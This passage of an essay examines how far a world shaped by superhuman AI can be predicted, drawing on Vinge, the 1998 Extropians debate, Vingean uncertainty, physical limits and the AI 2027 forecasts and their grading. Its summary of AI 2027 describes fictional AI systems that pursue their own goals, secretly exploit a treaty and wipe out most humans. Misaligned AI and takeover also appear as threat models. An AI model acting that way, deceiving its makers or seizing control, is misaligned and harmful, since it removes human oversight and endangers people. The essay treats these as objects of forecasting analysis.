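It follows that people today can know nothing about events after such minds take over. Vinge did not state the third premise, but his conclusion depends on it.

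His own comparison with a black hole counts against that premise. He remarks in the 2012 interview that only a few types of information can come out of a black hole. In general relativity these are its mass, electric charge and rotation, which are enough for astronomers to calculate how stars orbit it without knowing anything else about what is inside. The analogy suggests that we would be ignorant of almost everything about the later world but might know a few important things precisely.

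In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept. Thirteen did, including Hanson, and Vinge answered them before a two-week open discussion on the Extropians email list. Vinge noticed that these critics differed from his usual ones, who doubted that anyone could build a machine with human abilities. The most common objection this time was to the claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

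### How much superhuman minds would control

Nielsen questioned whether superhuman minds would direct events. Very intelligent beings may not want to run other people's lives, and he pointed out that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. Humans and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, depending on how one defines dominance. If superhuman machines filled a niche that people don't occupy, parts of human life would remain as predictable as they are now.

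Vinge found this plausible. He suggested that such machines might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster, but he warned that "second and third rate superhumans" might stay behind in our territory.

The philosopher Max More argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and slower machines. Even if it appeared suddenly, its effects would spread at the pace of the organizations around it, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". This is a good reason to expect gradual early effects, but it weakens as machines take over the work of those organizations, and Vinge thought superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure.

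These objections limit Vinge's conclusion to the parts of life that superhuman minds control, which could still be most of them.

### Whether people could understand a greater mind

Hanson thought the goldfish was a poor comparison because it works only if all minds lie on a single line from stupid to clever and none can understand another much further along. He believed that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express and eventually compute a huge range of things, and much more restricted ones. People are general in this sense, and so are some very stupid computer programs, which Hanson said could understand almost anything if someone explained it in enough detail.

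Groups also understand things that no member does. Damien Sullivan, another commenter, had heard that no single person can fully understand a Boeing 747, yet companies build them and passengers correctly expect them to land.

The assumption that intelligence falls on a single scale fits current AI badly. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's category of "savant" AI, which is superhuman in some areas and far below people in others. Such a system and a person could each fail to understand the other, but in different subjects.

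Sullivan took the argument from generality furthest. A person with enough paper and time can carry out any computation that a computer can. Sullivan therefore likened the difference between superhuman minds and people to that between a newer and an older computer, rather than that between a computer and a wristwatch. Sullivan argued that an open-minded person could understand anything such a mind could do, "given time and data".

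The thesis depends heavily on how much time people have. A person taking one step a second would need about 32 million years to work through what a processor running at 10^15 operations a second does in one second. Even then, they might not understand the computation as a whole, just as a clerk can check every entry in a company's accounts without seeing why the company is failing.

*Re: The Singularity*, a July 1998 post on the Extropians list, admits that a detailed understanding might be obsolete by the time anyone reached it. It gives the example of an old computer trying to break codes that a much newer one changes every day. If results appear ten times as fast as people absorb them, then after ten years people will have understood only the first year's results.

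Vinge had already distinguished speed from quality in his 1993 talk. He called a human-equivalent mind running very fast "weakly superhuman" and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of "doggy living". He expected the most important superhuman minds to differ from ours in quality, as ours differ from the dog's.

Hanson's answer about the goldfish also applies to the dog, since extra time doesn't give a dog language. The disagreement is then about whether another threshold exists above general abstract thought, as large as the one between dogs and people. Nobody has described such a threshold, though perhaps nobody could if it were beyond our understanding.

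The best evidence against such a threshold comes from computer science. Given enough time and memory, the simplest general-purpose computer could compute anything that any computer yet built can. This includes quantum computers, which may be vastly faster at some tasks. The evidence supports Hanson and Sullivan on what people could understand in principle, but it doesn't show that anyone could understand it within a lifetime.

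### Whether foresight requires understanding

Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the discussion on the list, challenged the premise that we must model minds to foresee events. Insects probably have no understanding, but their instincts work as a model of the world. Butterflies' instinct to avoid large animals, for example, correctly predicts that some of the people who approach want to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived alongside people without understanding human purposes. Finney concluded that we may be able to predict some simple aspects of superhuman behaviour while understanding very little of the thought behind it.

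Insects can predict some human behaviour, so a lesser mind can foresee something of what a greater one will do, but this isn't very reassuring. Insects' instincts evolved over a very long time among large animals, yet didn't prepare them for insecticides. When people began spraying houses with DDT in the 1940s, flies died in enormous numbers, though resistant strains spread within a few years. An animal can therefore predict our routine behaviour and still fail to foresee the action that affects it most. People also have no experience of superhuman minds, so they haven't had the chance to learn even the routine behaviour of such minds.

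For Nielsen, making a prediction means giving different probabilities to different futures. Calling an event predictable seldom means it is certain. Before the 1996 US presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but there was good reason to give Clinton a very high probability.

Complete unpredictability would mean giving every future the same probability, which is hard even to define. If we count two futures, one in which humanity survives and one in which it goes extinct, each gets 50%. If we split survival into survival on Earth and survival elsewhere, there are three futures, and the probability of extinction falls to a third, although we have learned nothing new. Anyone who assigns probabilities must therefore decide which futures to treat as equally likely, and that takes some judgment about the world.

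During the discussion, Vinge himself ranked several scenarios by likelihood. He considered a very rapid transition through networks of many small computers the most likely of them.

Bostrom objected that complete unpredictability would leave us no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since we couldn't anticipate how anything we did would affect it. Complete unpredictability is a very strong claim, because it means that nobody could know what the later world will be like, not just that we don't know now.

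Being unwelcome doesn't make the claim's consequence false, but Vinge could not consistently accept it. In his 1993 talk, he said that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" and can make things happen in less harmful ways. In his reply to Hanson, he wrote that if the transition is slow, speculating about superhuman minds is a matter of life and death.

Influencing an outcome also takes much less knowledge than predicting it. Suppose a more careful design raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51%. The result is still about as uncertain as a coin toss, but the designers have an excellent reason to choose the careful design.

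### Vinge's replies

Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that its existence would lead to progress that is "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a mind with human-level cognition could understand higher ones at least in a general way. He still intuitively favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible.

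Vinge described a superhuman that people could imagine fairly well. Its self-aware part might be no deeper than a human mind, but it would have extraordinarily good intuition because a vast amount of unconscious processing would supply it with ideas. Vinge saw this as an extension of our own situation, since self-awareness is probably only a small part of the human mind. We could presumably talk to such a being and follow its reasons, though perhaps neither side would know where its best ideas came from.

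Hanson accepted the milder wording and argued that the real dispute was about timing. In his view, most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might become very hard to imagine over the next billion years, but Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Nine days later, Hanson complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

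This is a little unfair, because the milder claim can be tested. Vinge thought Twain would need a day or two to catch up with more than a century of change. Researchers could ask people who had missed the last ten years to catch up, and repeat the experiment every decade. If the time they needed rose from days to months, and eventually to more than a lifetime, progress would have become less understandable in the sense Vinge meant.

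He did not stick to the milder claim. In an interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, given after he retired from San Diego State University in 2000 (Norwescon, 2009), he called the post-singularity world "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity". In 2012 he again called it unintelligible, except to people who had amplified their own intelligence. By then he was using the goldfish comparison as he had before the symposium, without answering Hanson's objection to it.

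A future driven by superhuman minds would be partly predictable, since even insects can foresee some of what people do. But we probably can't predict the particular actions and discoveries of such minds, and we may not understand many of them in time for it to matter. It is still an open question whether they would have ideas that no human could ever understand, although the evidence from computer science is against it.

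### Vingean uncertainty

At the symposium, Yudkowsky defended one of the strongest versions of the unknowability claim. His answer to what life would be like after the singularity was "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. He later developed a more precise idea and named it after Vinge.

*Vingean uncertainty* is an article on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky published explanations of such ideas. It describes how, when we think about sufficiently intelligent programs, we become less confident of predicting their exact actions but more confident of the final outcome. The article explicitly rejects the view that we can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves.

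The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Yudkowsky (2015) argues in *Cognitive uncontainability* that if you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the move you predicted it would make in your place. Deep Blue's programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted all its moves, although they knew it would try to win.

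As with MacIntyre's wheel, a complete prediction would already be the thing predicted, in this case Deep Blue's skill.

Chess ratings show how predictable the outcome can be. If one player's Elo rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half.

| Rating advantage | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
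| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

If you have a 50% chance of guessing each of a player's moves, your chance of guessing 40 in a row is about one in a trillion. But if the player has an 800-point rating advantage, you can still be at least 98% sure that they will win.

To predict whether a chess player will win, we need to know something about the player, because moves that are hard to predict aren't necessarily good. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* describes an opponent who picks at random among moves that look reasonable to us. This opponent may be as hard to predict as the former world champion Magnus Carlsen or the chess program Stockfish, but we have no reason to expect the random moves to turn out surprisingly good.

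Unpredictability isn't evidence of superior intelligence. Yudkowsky notes that a program less competent than a person could still be unpredictable if it searched among options that people find hard to consider.

*What is Vinge's principle?* also restricts the argument to "rich" domains, those too complicated for the weaker player to play perfectly. Noughts and crosses is not one of them, because anyone can learn to play it perfectly, and then even a superintelligence couldn't play better. In chess, a weaker player can predict some of a stronger player's moves, such as when only one move is legal, but can't predict them in every position.

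Yudkowsky observes that even a novice who can't predict a chess program's moves can be sure it won't reach out and knock over the board. The superhuman minds Vinge described would act in the world, where nobody has a complete list of possible actions, so it would be harder to rule actions out in this way.

### Knowing the goal and the competence

We can predict the result of a stronger player's moves only if we know what the player wants and whether they can get it. In an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky explains that he can predict the outcome of Kasparov's game because he knows what Kasparov wants and expects him to be powerful enough to get it. Similarly, someone whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city may not know which way the friend will turn next, but can still predict that they will end up at the airport.

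If we are wrong about an agent's goal, our forecast gets worse as the agent becomes more competent. A grandmaster playing a six-year-old daughter may want her to win, and has the skill to make sure she does. Anyone who knew only the players' strengths would confidently predict the wrong result.

Success also depends on the starting position. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* points out that even superhuman intelligence may not make up for starting a chess game without a queen. If two superhuman minds have incompatible goals, we need to know which is stronger, as well as what each wants, to predict which will win.

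The rules of chess define a player's goal, but nothing similar defines a superintelligence's goals. We can't predict anything specific from "it will achieve its goals" unless we know what those goals are. We could then predict that it would succeed, but not what it would do along the way. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* calls this kind of uncertainty a major challenge in dealing with a superintelligence that may be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers intended.

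Much of the future that Vinge called unknowable may be hard to predict only because nobody yet knows what the first superhuman minds will want, or whether there will be one or many. Research could reduce that ignorance, but it couldn't help if lesser minds can never model greater ones.

Superhuman minds would face the same uncertainty about their successors. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* notes that an agent building a more capable agent must approve the design without knowing exactly what the new agent will perceive, think or do. In recursive self-improvement, each generation must therefore judge the next by its goals and general competence. If Vinge's strong claim held for all minds, no generation could know anything about what a much more capable successor would do, so none could have a good reason to build one.

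### Checking a result that nobody foresaw

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% came with proof code that a computer can check.

The number of successes in such a project can be fairly easy to predict. Suppose a company has a list of 4,000 problems, and its model solves 37 of 400 chosen at random. The company can then expect the model to solve about 370 of the whole list, give or take 60. It still won't know which of the remaining problems the model will solve, or how.

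A person can check a result without being able to foresee it. For example, it takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is correct without knowing how someone found the factors or being able to find them alone. Similarly, the proof-checking language Lean checks that every step of a proof follows from fixed rules, so a simple program can verify the work of a mathematician or model far more capable than itself.

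Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement written in the code. Someone still has to read that statement and its definitions and check that they match the claim in the paper. For example, Lean would reject a step that depended on a wrong plus or minus sign, but if the wrong sign were in the statement itself, Lean could accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

Mathematicians who understand a proof can also explain why the theorem is true and use the idea elsewhere. They have already done this with some results from AI. For example, the output of GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, suggested a method for studying sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Jared Lichtman, Terence Tao and others used the method to prove two conjectures from 1966. Mathematicians seem to have overlooked it since Paul Erdős's influential 1935 paper on the subject.

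In that case, mathematicians were in Twain's position. They had not foreseen the method, but they understood it once they saw it and took it further than the model had. A goldfish could not do that with a human idea. But people had posed the problems in familiar concepts, so this is weak evidence about whether people could understand work that superhuman minds might do with concepts of their own.

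Chess gives a less encouraging example. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* reports that people still play at about the same strength and in a similar style after studying AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's superhuman chess program. Arguably the main lessons were to advance the pawn at the edge of the board a little more often and to be less afraid of sacrificing pawns. Perhaps there was little more to learn, as Hanson might expect. Or AlphaZero's advantage may lie in judging huge numbers of positions well, which nobody can turn into advice people could follow. If so, people could understand any one of its moves without acquiring its skill.

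People can check results they don't understand only if someone has stated exactly what counts as success. In his replies to the symposium, Vinge recalled once suggesting that after the singularity, any goal that people could state and objectively measure would be attainable. He accepted that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that would not be attainable, but the suggestion shows that even he was willing to predict results without knowing the methods.

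There is an objective standard for whether a proof succeeds, but no agreed standard for whether a new form of government would be good for the people living under it. If superhuman minds proposed one, people would have to try it on a small scale, understand it well enough to judge it, or trust the minds that proposed it.

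## What can still be predicted, and how reliably

The reliability of a forecast about superhuman technology depends on the reasons behind it. Forecasts that extend a growth curve become less reliable as a limit date approaches, but forecasts based on the speed-of-light limit are equally reliable at any pace of progress.

### How errors grow near a limit date

Suppose capability follows a hyperbola, as it does in the simplest models with a limit date,

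A = c/(t* − t),

and a forecaster knows the constant c but puts the limit date t* too late by d years. Dividing the forecast by the true value gives

(t* − t)/(t* + d − t) = 1/(1 + d/(t* − t)).

While d is small compared with the time left, this is about 1 − d/(t* − t), so the relative error is about d/(t* − t). If the forecaster's date is too early, d is negative and the forecast is too high. The table shows the effect of a one-year error in the date.

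| Years left | Approximate error | Date one year late | Date one year early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9% too low | 11% too high |
| 5 | 20% | 17% too low | 25% too high |
| 2 | 50% | 33% too low | 100% too high |
| 1 | 100% | 50% too low | infinite |
| 0.1 | 1,000% | 91% too low | no usable value |

The approximation fails completely in the last year before the singularity. If a forecaster's date for the singularity is a year too early, the formula gives infinite capability on that date, when the true value is still finite, and negative values afterward.

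The same mistake does much less harm on an exponential curve. If a quantity grows 10% a year and the forecaster puts the whole curve a year late, every forecast is 9% too low, however far ahead it is. This assumes the forecaster knows the growth rate. Someone who expects 11% growth when the true rate is 10% will be about 9% too high after ten years and 57% too high after fifty.

Solving the hyperbola for time gives t = t* − c/A, so an error of d years in the limit date shifts the predicted date of every level by d years. Near a limit, it is therefore much easier to predict when capability will reach a given level than how high it will be on a given day. In the speed explosion, computers are 4/(4 − t) times faster after t years. A forecaster who puts the limit a week too late will also put the tenth and twentieth doublings a week too late. But for the day before the true limit, the same forecaster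 will predict that computers are about 180 times faster than at the start, when they will be about 1,460 times faster.

If we know the limit date to within d years and can tolerate a 10% error, our prediction horizon is about 10d years before that date. Von Foerster and his colleagues gave their limit date a margin of 5.5 years, so their 10% horizon was in the early 1970s. Even if population had followed a hyperbola, it could have been twice their forecast by the end of 2015.

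### Limits that hold at any speed

In his 1998 reply to Vinge, Nielsen argued that we can learn a lot about what future technologies can't do without knowing what those technologies are. One of his examples is Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity, which implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past. There is no evidence that anyone can send messages into the past, and there is good reason to think they can't, so faster-than-light signalling is very probably impossible too.

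The speed of light allows precise forecasts about a future we otherwise know almost nothing about. Anyone who sends a question to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, will wait more than eight years for a reply. Nothing a superintelligence does on Earth in 2040 can affect anyone a hundred light-years away before 2140. The limit also applies inside a computer, since light takes a third of a nanosecond to travel ten centimetres. If every round of self-improvement needs a signal to cross a machine of that size, the generation time has a minimum, and by Ord's theorem there is no limit date.

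Nielsen's second example is the no-cloning theorem, which two groups found in 1982. It rules out any device that can copy an unknown quantum state. Suppose a device turns state 0 into two copies, 00, and state 1 into 11. A quantum system can also be in a blend of the two, 0 + 1 (leaving out scale factors). In quantum mechanics, the effect of a device on a blend is the blend of its effects, so this device must turn 0 + 1 into

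00 + 11.

But two copies of the blend would be

(0 + 1)(0 + 1) = 00 + 01 + 10 + 11,

which is a different state. The proof uses only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. They may therefore have overlooked other limits that already follow from what they know.

Physics also limits the speed of computers. A system with energy E can change from one distinguishable state to another at most 2E/(πħ) times a second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2000) applied this limit to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer that turns its entire mass into usable energy. He calculated that it could perform at most 5.4258 × 10^50 operations a second, on about 10^31 bits. From outside, it would appear to have a temperature of about a billion degrees.

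If a one-kilogram processor now performs around 10^15 operations a second, it is about 119 doublings below this ceiling. Reaching it would take about 237 years with a doubling every two years, but just under four years in the speed explosion.

The estimate of the ceiling may be too high. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues for a limit a thousand times lower for computers that do many operations in parallel, and a billion times lower for those that do one at a time. A ceiling a thousand times lower removes ten doublings, so computers would reach it twenty years sooner on the exponential curve, but far less than a second sooner in the speed explosion.

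Even computers that reach the physical limits of computing will face mathematical ones. Nielsen's example is Succinct Circuit Value, which asks for the output of a logic circuit, given only a short description of how to build it. A description of n bits can specify a circuit with around 2^n parts. The time hierarchy theorem implies that no program for an ordinary computer can solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of n. Nielsen wrote that this had been proved for quantum computers too. The theorem doesn't prove that, though few experts expect quantum computers to be able to solve every case that quickly.

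If no method is faster than working through the circuit part by part, Lloyd's computer could take 94 years to process a 200-bit recipe and about 10^32 years to process a 300-bit one.

The weakest assumption behind the physical limits is that today's theories hold under untested conditions, though this is fairly safe for the best-tested theories. When relativity replaced Newton's mechanics, Newton's predictions for slow-moving objects remained almost exactly right. The greater problem is that the limits are remote. A civilization could change beyond recognition without coming near 10^50 operations a second, and few people need to solve Succinct Circuit Value. Nielsen admitted that such constraints were arguably not very interesting, and he wasn't sure we could say much about future political and economic institutions.

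### Predicting from goals

In his 1998 comments on Vinge, Bostrom argued that the values of the first superintelligences could help predict what happens after the singularity. People will create these minds, or become them, and so can influence what they value. A superintelligence with very advanced technology could then make the world conform to its values. Bostrom also thought it would have no reason to change its most fundamental values. He considered the tendency to rebel in favour of a worthier goal to be at most a feature of human psychology, which other intelligent beings need not share.

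He concluded that the future may contain a small number of "tracks", each leading to the state of the world that contains as much as possible of whatever the dominant minds value. To forecast the long-run future, we would list the values that the most influential people are likely to hold when superintelligence arrives, and work out the end state for each. We wouldn't need to know how the minds get there, just as we can predict that a chess master will win without predicting the moves.

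The weakest assumption is that the makers of a superintelligence can give it the values they intend. Bostrom allowed for failure but described it as the result of a serious mistake. People who have since tried to forecast the goals of advanced AI are much less confident. One of them is Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. His team had to choose specific goals for its fictional AI systems, and supposed that they would come to value for their own sake things that are useful for almost any purpose, as money is for people. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled giving this guess a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, so even a team that had studied the question closely thought its guess was probably wrong.

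Knowing the values would also leave a lot unknown. Bostrom pointed out, for example, that it might be hard to compute which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, and that we might not be able to imagine what life in such a world would be like.

Some predictions hold for superintelligent minds with many different values. Bostrom expected such minds to spread through space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. A mind that wants pleasure, knowledge or (in his example) park benches can get more of it with more matter and energy, so we can make this forecast without knowing which it wants, as long as it wants as much as possible. We see no such expansion from elsewhere, so if Bostrom is right about how superintelligent minds behave, they must be rare or too far away for us to have noticed.

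### Predicting from competition

Bostrom suspected that one power would prevail. If many independent minds compete instead, we can predict some of their behaviour without knowing their values, because those that compete badly will lose their share of resources. Hanson has made the most use of this argument from selection. Finney thought that people might be able to reach simple conclusions like Hanson's about minds far beyond their own.

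Selection favors the kinds of software minds that multiply fastest. Suppose 99% of these minds belong to a kind that doubles its population every two years, and 1% to a kind that doubles every year. The ratio of the faster kind to the slower grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year, so the faster kind becomes the majority after a little over thirteen years. To predict this, we need to know only how fast each kind can copy itself and that nothing will stop it. A forecaster could therefore expect a world with many competing minds to contain mostly minds that are good at acquiring resources and making copies, even if their designers preferred something else.

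Economics gives a similar prediction about wages. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagined a world where companies can copy software versions of human brains. If anyone can make another worker for the cost of its hardware and electricity, employers have little reason to pay much more than that. Wages therefore fall towards that cost, while the economy's total output grows very quickly. The prediction depends on cheap copying, but not on how the software works.

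The weakest assumption here is that competition continues. A single company, government or AI system that controlled the supply of computers could decide how many copies anyone makes and what they earn. Selection would then hardly operate and the controller's values would matter enormously, so its goals would be a better basis for prediction than competition. Predictions from competition are better suited to a future with many competing powers, whose values count for less. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of future is coming can still make both kinds of prediction, but only as conditional on whether one power dominates.

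Economic reasoning can also be wrong about speed. In 1998 Hanson argued that making thought cheaper or faster would cause a one-time jump in output, not permanently faster growth. He noted as evidence that computer aids had made engineers much more capable for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because their design tasks had become harder too. That inference was reasonable given aids that did only part of an engineer's work, but it applies less to AI systems that can take over whole research tasks and whose own improvement depends on that research.

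### A dated scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to forecast an intelligence explosion in detail. It describes month by month how a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. The team extended existing trends, ran about 25 role-playing exercises and collected comments from more than a hundred people. They chose 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

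*AI 2027* describes its own task as "impossible" and compares it to predicting how a third world war would go. Its forecast is much more confident up to the end of 2026, a period it covers mainly by extending straight-line trends. In the scenario, AI is already speeding up AI research in early 2026, but the effects become large only in 2027. The forecast therefore bends the trends upwards from then on, and the paper describes this part as much less predictable. AI takes about a year in the scenario to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything, but according to the paper this could plausibly happen five times faster or slower, which gives a range of about ten weeks to five years.

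The scenario continues past superintelligence and has two endings. In one, the leading company slows down for a few months and builds AI that shares its makers' goals. In the other, it keeps racing against China, and its AI systems pursue goals of their own. Robots build more robots in 2028, and the United States and China make a deal that their AI systems secretly exploit. By 2030 the systems control nearly everything and kill almost all humans with a biological weapon.

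This part of the story contains few new inventions. Its events follow mostly from what the AI systems want and from the rivalry between two governments. Lifland considers it overdetermined that misaligned systems would take over once everyone defers to them, but the weapon was only one mechanism the writers chose. They were confident about the result but not the method, which fits Vingean uncertainty.

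On AXRP, Lifland also describes a difficulty with detailed scenarios. Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true. Ten independent details that are each 80% likely have only an 11% chance of all being right. Choosing the most likely event at each step doesn't solve the problem. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome in any given month is that it doesn't happen. But over five years there is an 84% chance of at least one such event, so a story that always follows the most likely course will probably leave out something extraordinary.

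### How the scenario has fared

The AI Futures Project checked the early forecasts of its own AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Overall, the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
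| OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The grade depends on how one compares the forecast with the outcome. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the forecast's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the published graph, which contained an error. Averaging all the individual forecasts, instead of first averaging within each category, raises the overall figure from about 65% to 75%. Much of that increase comes from forecasts of computing power, which were mostly accurate and make up almost half the list.

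At 65% of the predicted pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Outside forecasters from FutureSearch, who had worked with the authors' models in 2025, had also expected a later date because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. The authors moved their own dates later during 2025, then earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because new models were completing longer tasks than expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again.

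A much larger revision came in November, after METR studied progress at Anthropic. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR estimated that a combined score for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

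Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that an acceleration of this size is five months ahead of the original scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of it. They now all expect an AI researcher better than the best human ones to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this an even chance before 2029.

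That revision moved the expected date by at least a year when the event was less than two and a half years away. If progress near that event were hyperbolic, an error of this size in the date would make any forecast of how capable AI will be in 2028 almost worthless. The revision also relies on a guess about the share due to AI, and METR removed some of the supporting evidence from the public version of its report. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, METR got speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. The new date may well be closer to the truth than the August one, but there is little reason to expect it to be final.

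Publishing the forecast might also help prevent what it predicts. The authors argue that a pause in frontier AI development is urgent because the date is so near. If companies or governments agree to one, the superhuman researcher won't arrive in 2027. Because of the forecast's condition about deliberate slowdowns, it wouldn't be wrong in that case, but nobody could check it either.

### Planning without naming the inventions

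In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper for Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse avoid most of these problems by not predicting specific inventions or exact dates. They start from the possibility that AI will bring about a century of progress in a decade, and ask what that would demand of people and institutions. To make the idea concrete, they imagine the last century compressed into ten years.

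If history ran ten times faster, the roughly three years from the start of the Manhattan Project to Hiroshima would shrink to less than four months, and the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. But people would still need as much sleep, and elections would still come every few years. We can therefore predict that decisions which depend on human deliberation would fall behind technology, even if we can't name any technology that would cause trouble.

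MacAskill and Moorhouse list the kinds of challenge they expect, including AI takeover, highly destructive weapons, new ways for a small group to concentrate power or lock in its values, the treatment of digital minds, and the question of who governs space. One heading is "unknown unknowns". These categories are far more likely to be right than any particular weapon or treaty in *AI 2027*, but they are less useful to someone drafting a treaty. Rescher described this same trade-off between detail and confidence.

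They also ask which challenges people can leave until trustworthy superintelligent advisers exist. Waiting is reasonable if the advisers will arrive in time, since they should be better at solving the problem, but not if the opportunity to deal with it closes early, if early decisions set precedents, or if preparations take a long time. For example, a government can wait to decide how to use a distant galaxy, but it may need rules about who owns resources in space before the first company claims them.

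This method needs only a rough idea of the order of events. Its weakest assumption is that planners have chosen the right categories. A planner in 1925 could have foreseen more destructive weapons, but would probably not have thought to prepare for computers.

### Measured accuracy

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. On average the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. In *Superforecasting* (2015), written with Dan Gardner, he reported that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Later tournaments identified "superforecasters", who did much better and were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters were 100 days ahead. But most of the questions in those tournaments were about outcomes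 that would be known within about a year.

Accuracy falls faster on some subjects than on others. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts up to 25 years old about things that change slowly. Specialists beat non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

Forecasts about AI have mostly underestimated its progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also forecast AI's scores on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, superforecasters gave a 12% probability to the scores AI achieved, and experts gave 30%.

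More recent forecasts show the same pattern. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and AI experts less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that a good rule would have been to assume whatever these leaders expected in six months would take six to eighteen months.

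Superforecasters' usual habits may explain their poor results here. They tend to start from how often something has happened before and adjust cautiously, which works well for elections and coups. When progress speeds up, relying on the past rate makes their forecasts too low. Leaders of AI companies also see unreleased models, which gives them better information about the next six months but not the next ten years.

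Some forecasts were too high. AI Futures Project reports that respondents to a survey about 2025 expected AI to reach 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best score was 81%. The same respondents underestimated the combined revenue of leading AI companies by a factor of about two. By contrast, the two-year scorecard *Situational Awareness*, which grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays of that name, finds revenue well below the roughly $100 billion a year he had sketched. Even the highest estimate in the spring of 2026 was about $60 billion.

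The most famous predictions have a worse record than the surveys. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven well-known predictions, five of which had been settled by September. Only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true. The other four all gave dates that were too early, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five cases are far too few to estimate anyone's accuracy, and the site chose the most prominent claims, which are probably the boldest. But they do show that whether forecasts are too early or too late depends on who makes them.

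Forecasters who follow the field closely can also be wrong by large factors over a short time. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author had expected AI to handle software tasks about four times longer than those in METR's tests if the results were easy to check. The actual figure was about twenty times, and possibly over a hundred. The forecast was about how much AI's abilities would vary between kinds of task, which a curve for average progress doesn't show.

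Tetlock's five years came from a period when technology and politics changed at a fairly ordinary speed. If accuracy falls with the amount of change rather than the number of years, a tenfold acceleration would shrink those five years to six months. Predictions about slow things, such as the time a signal takes to reach another star, would be as accurate as they are now. But a government trying to predict what AI could do by the next election would be in roughly the position of an expert in 1985 trying to predict 2025.
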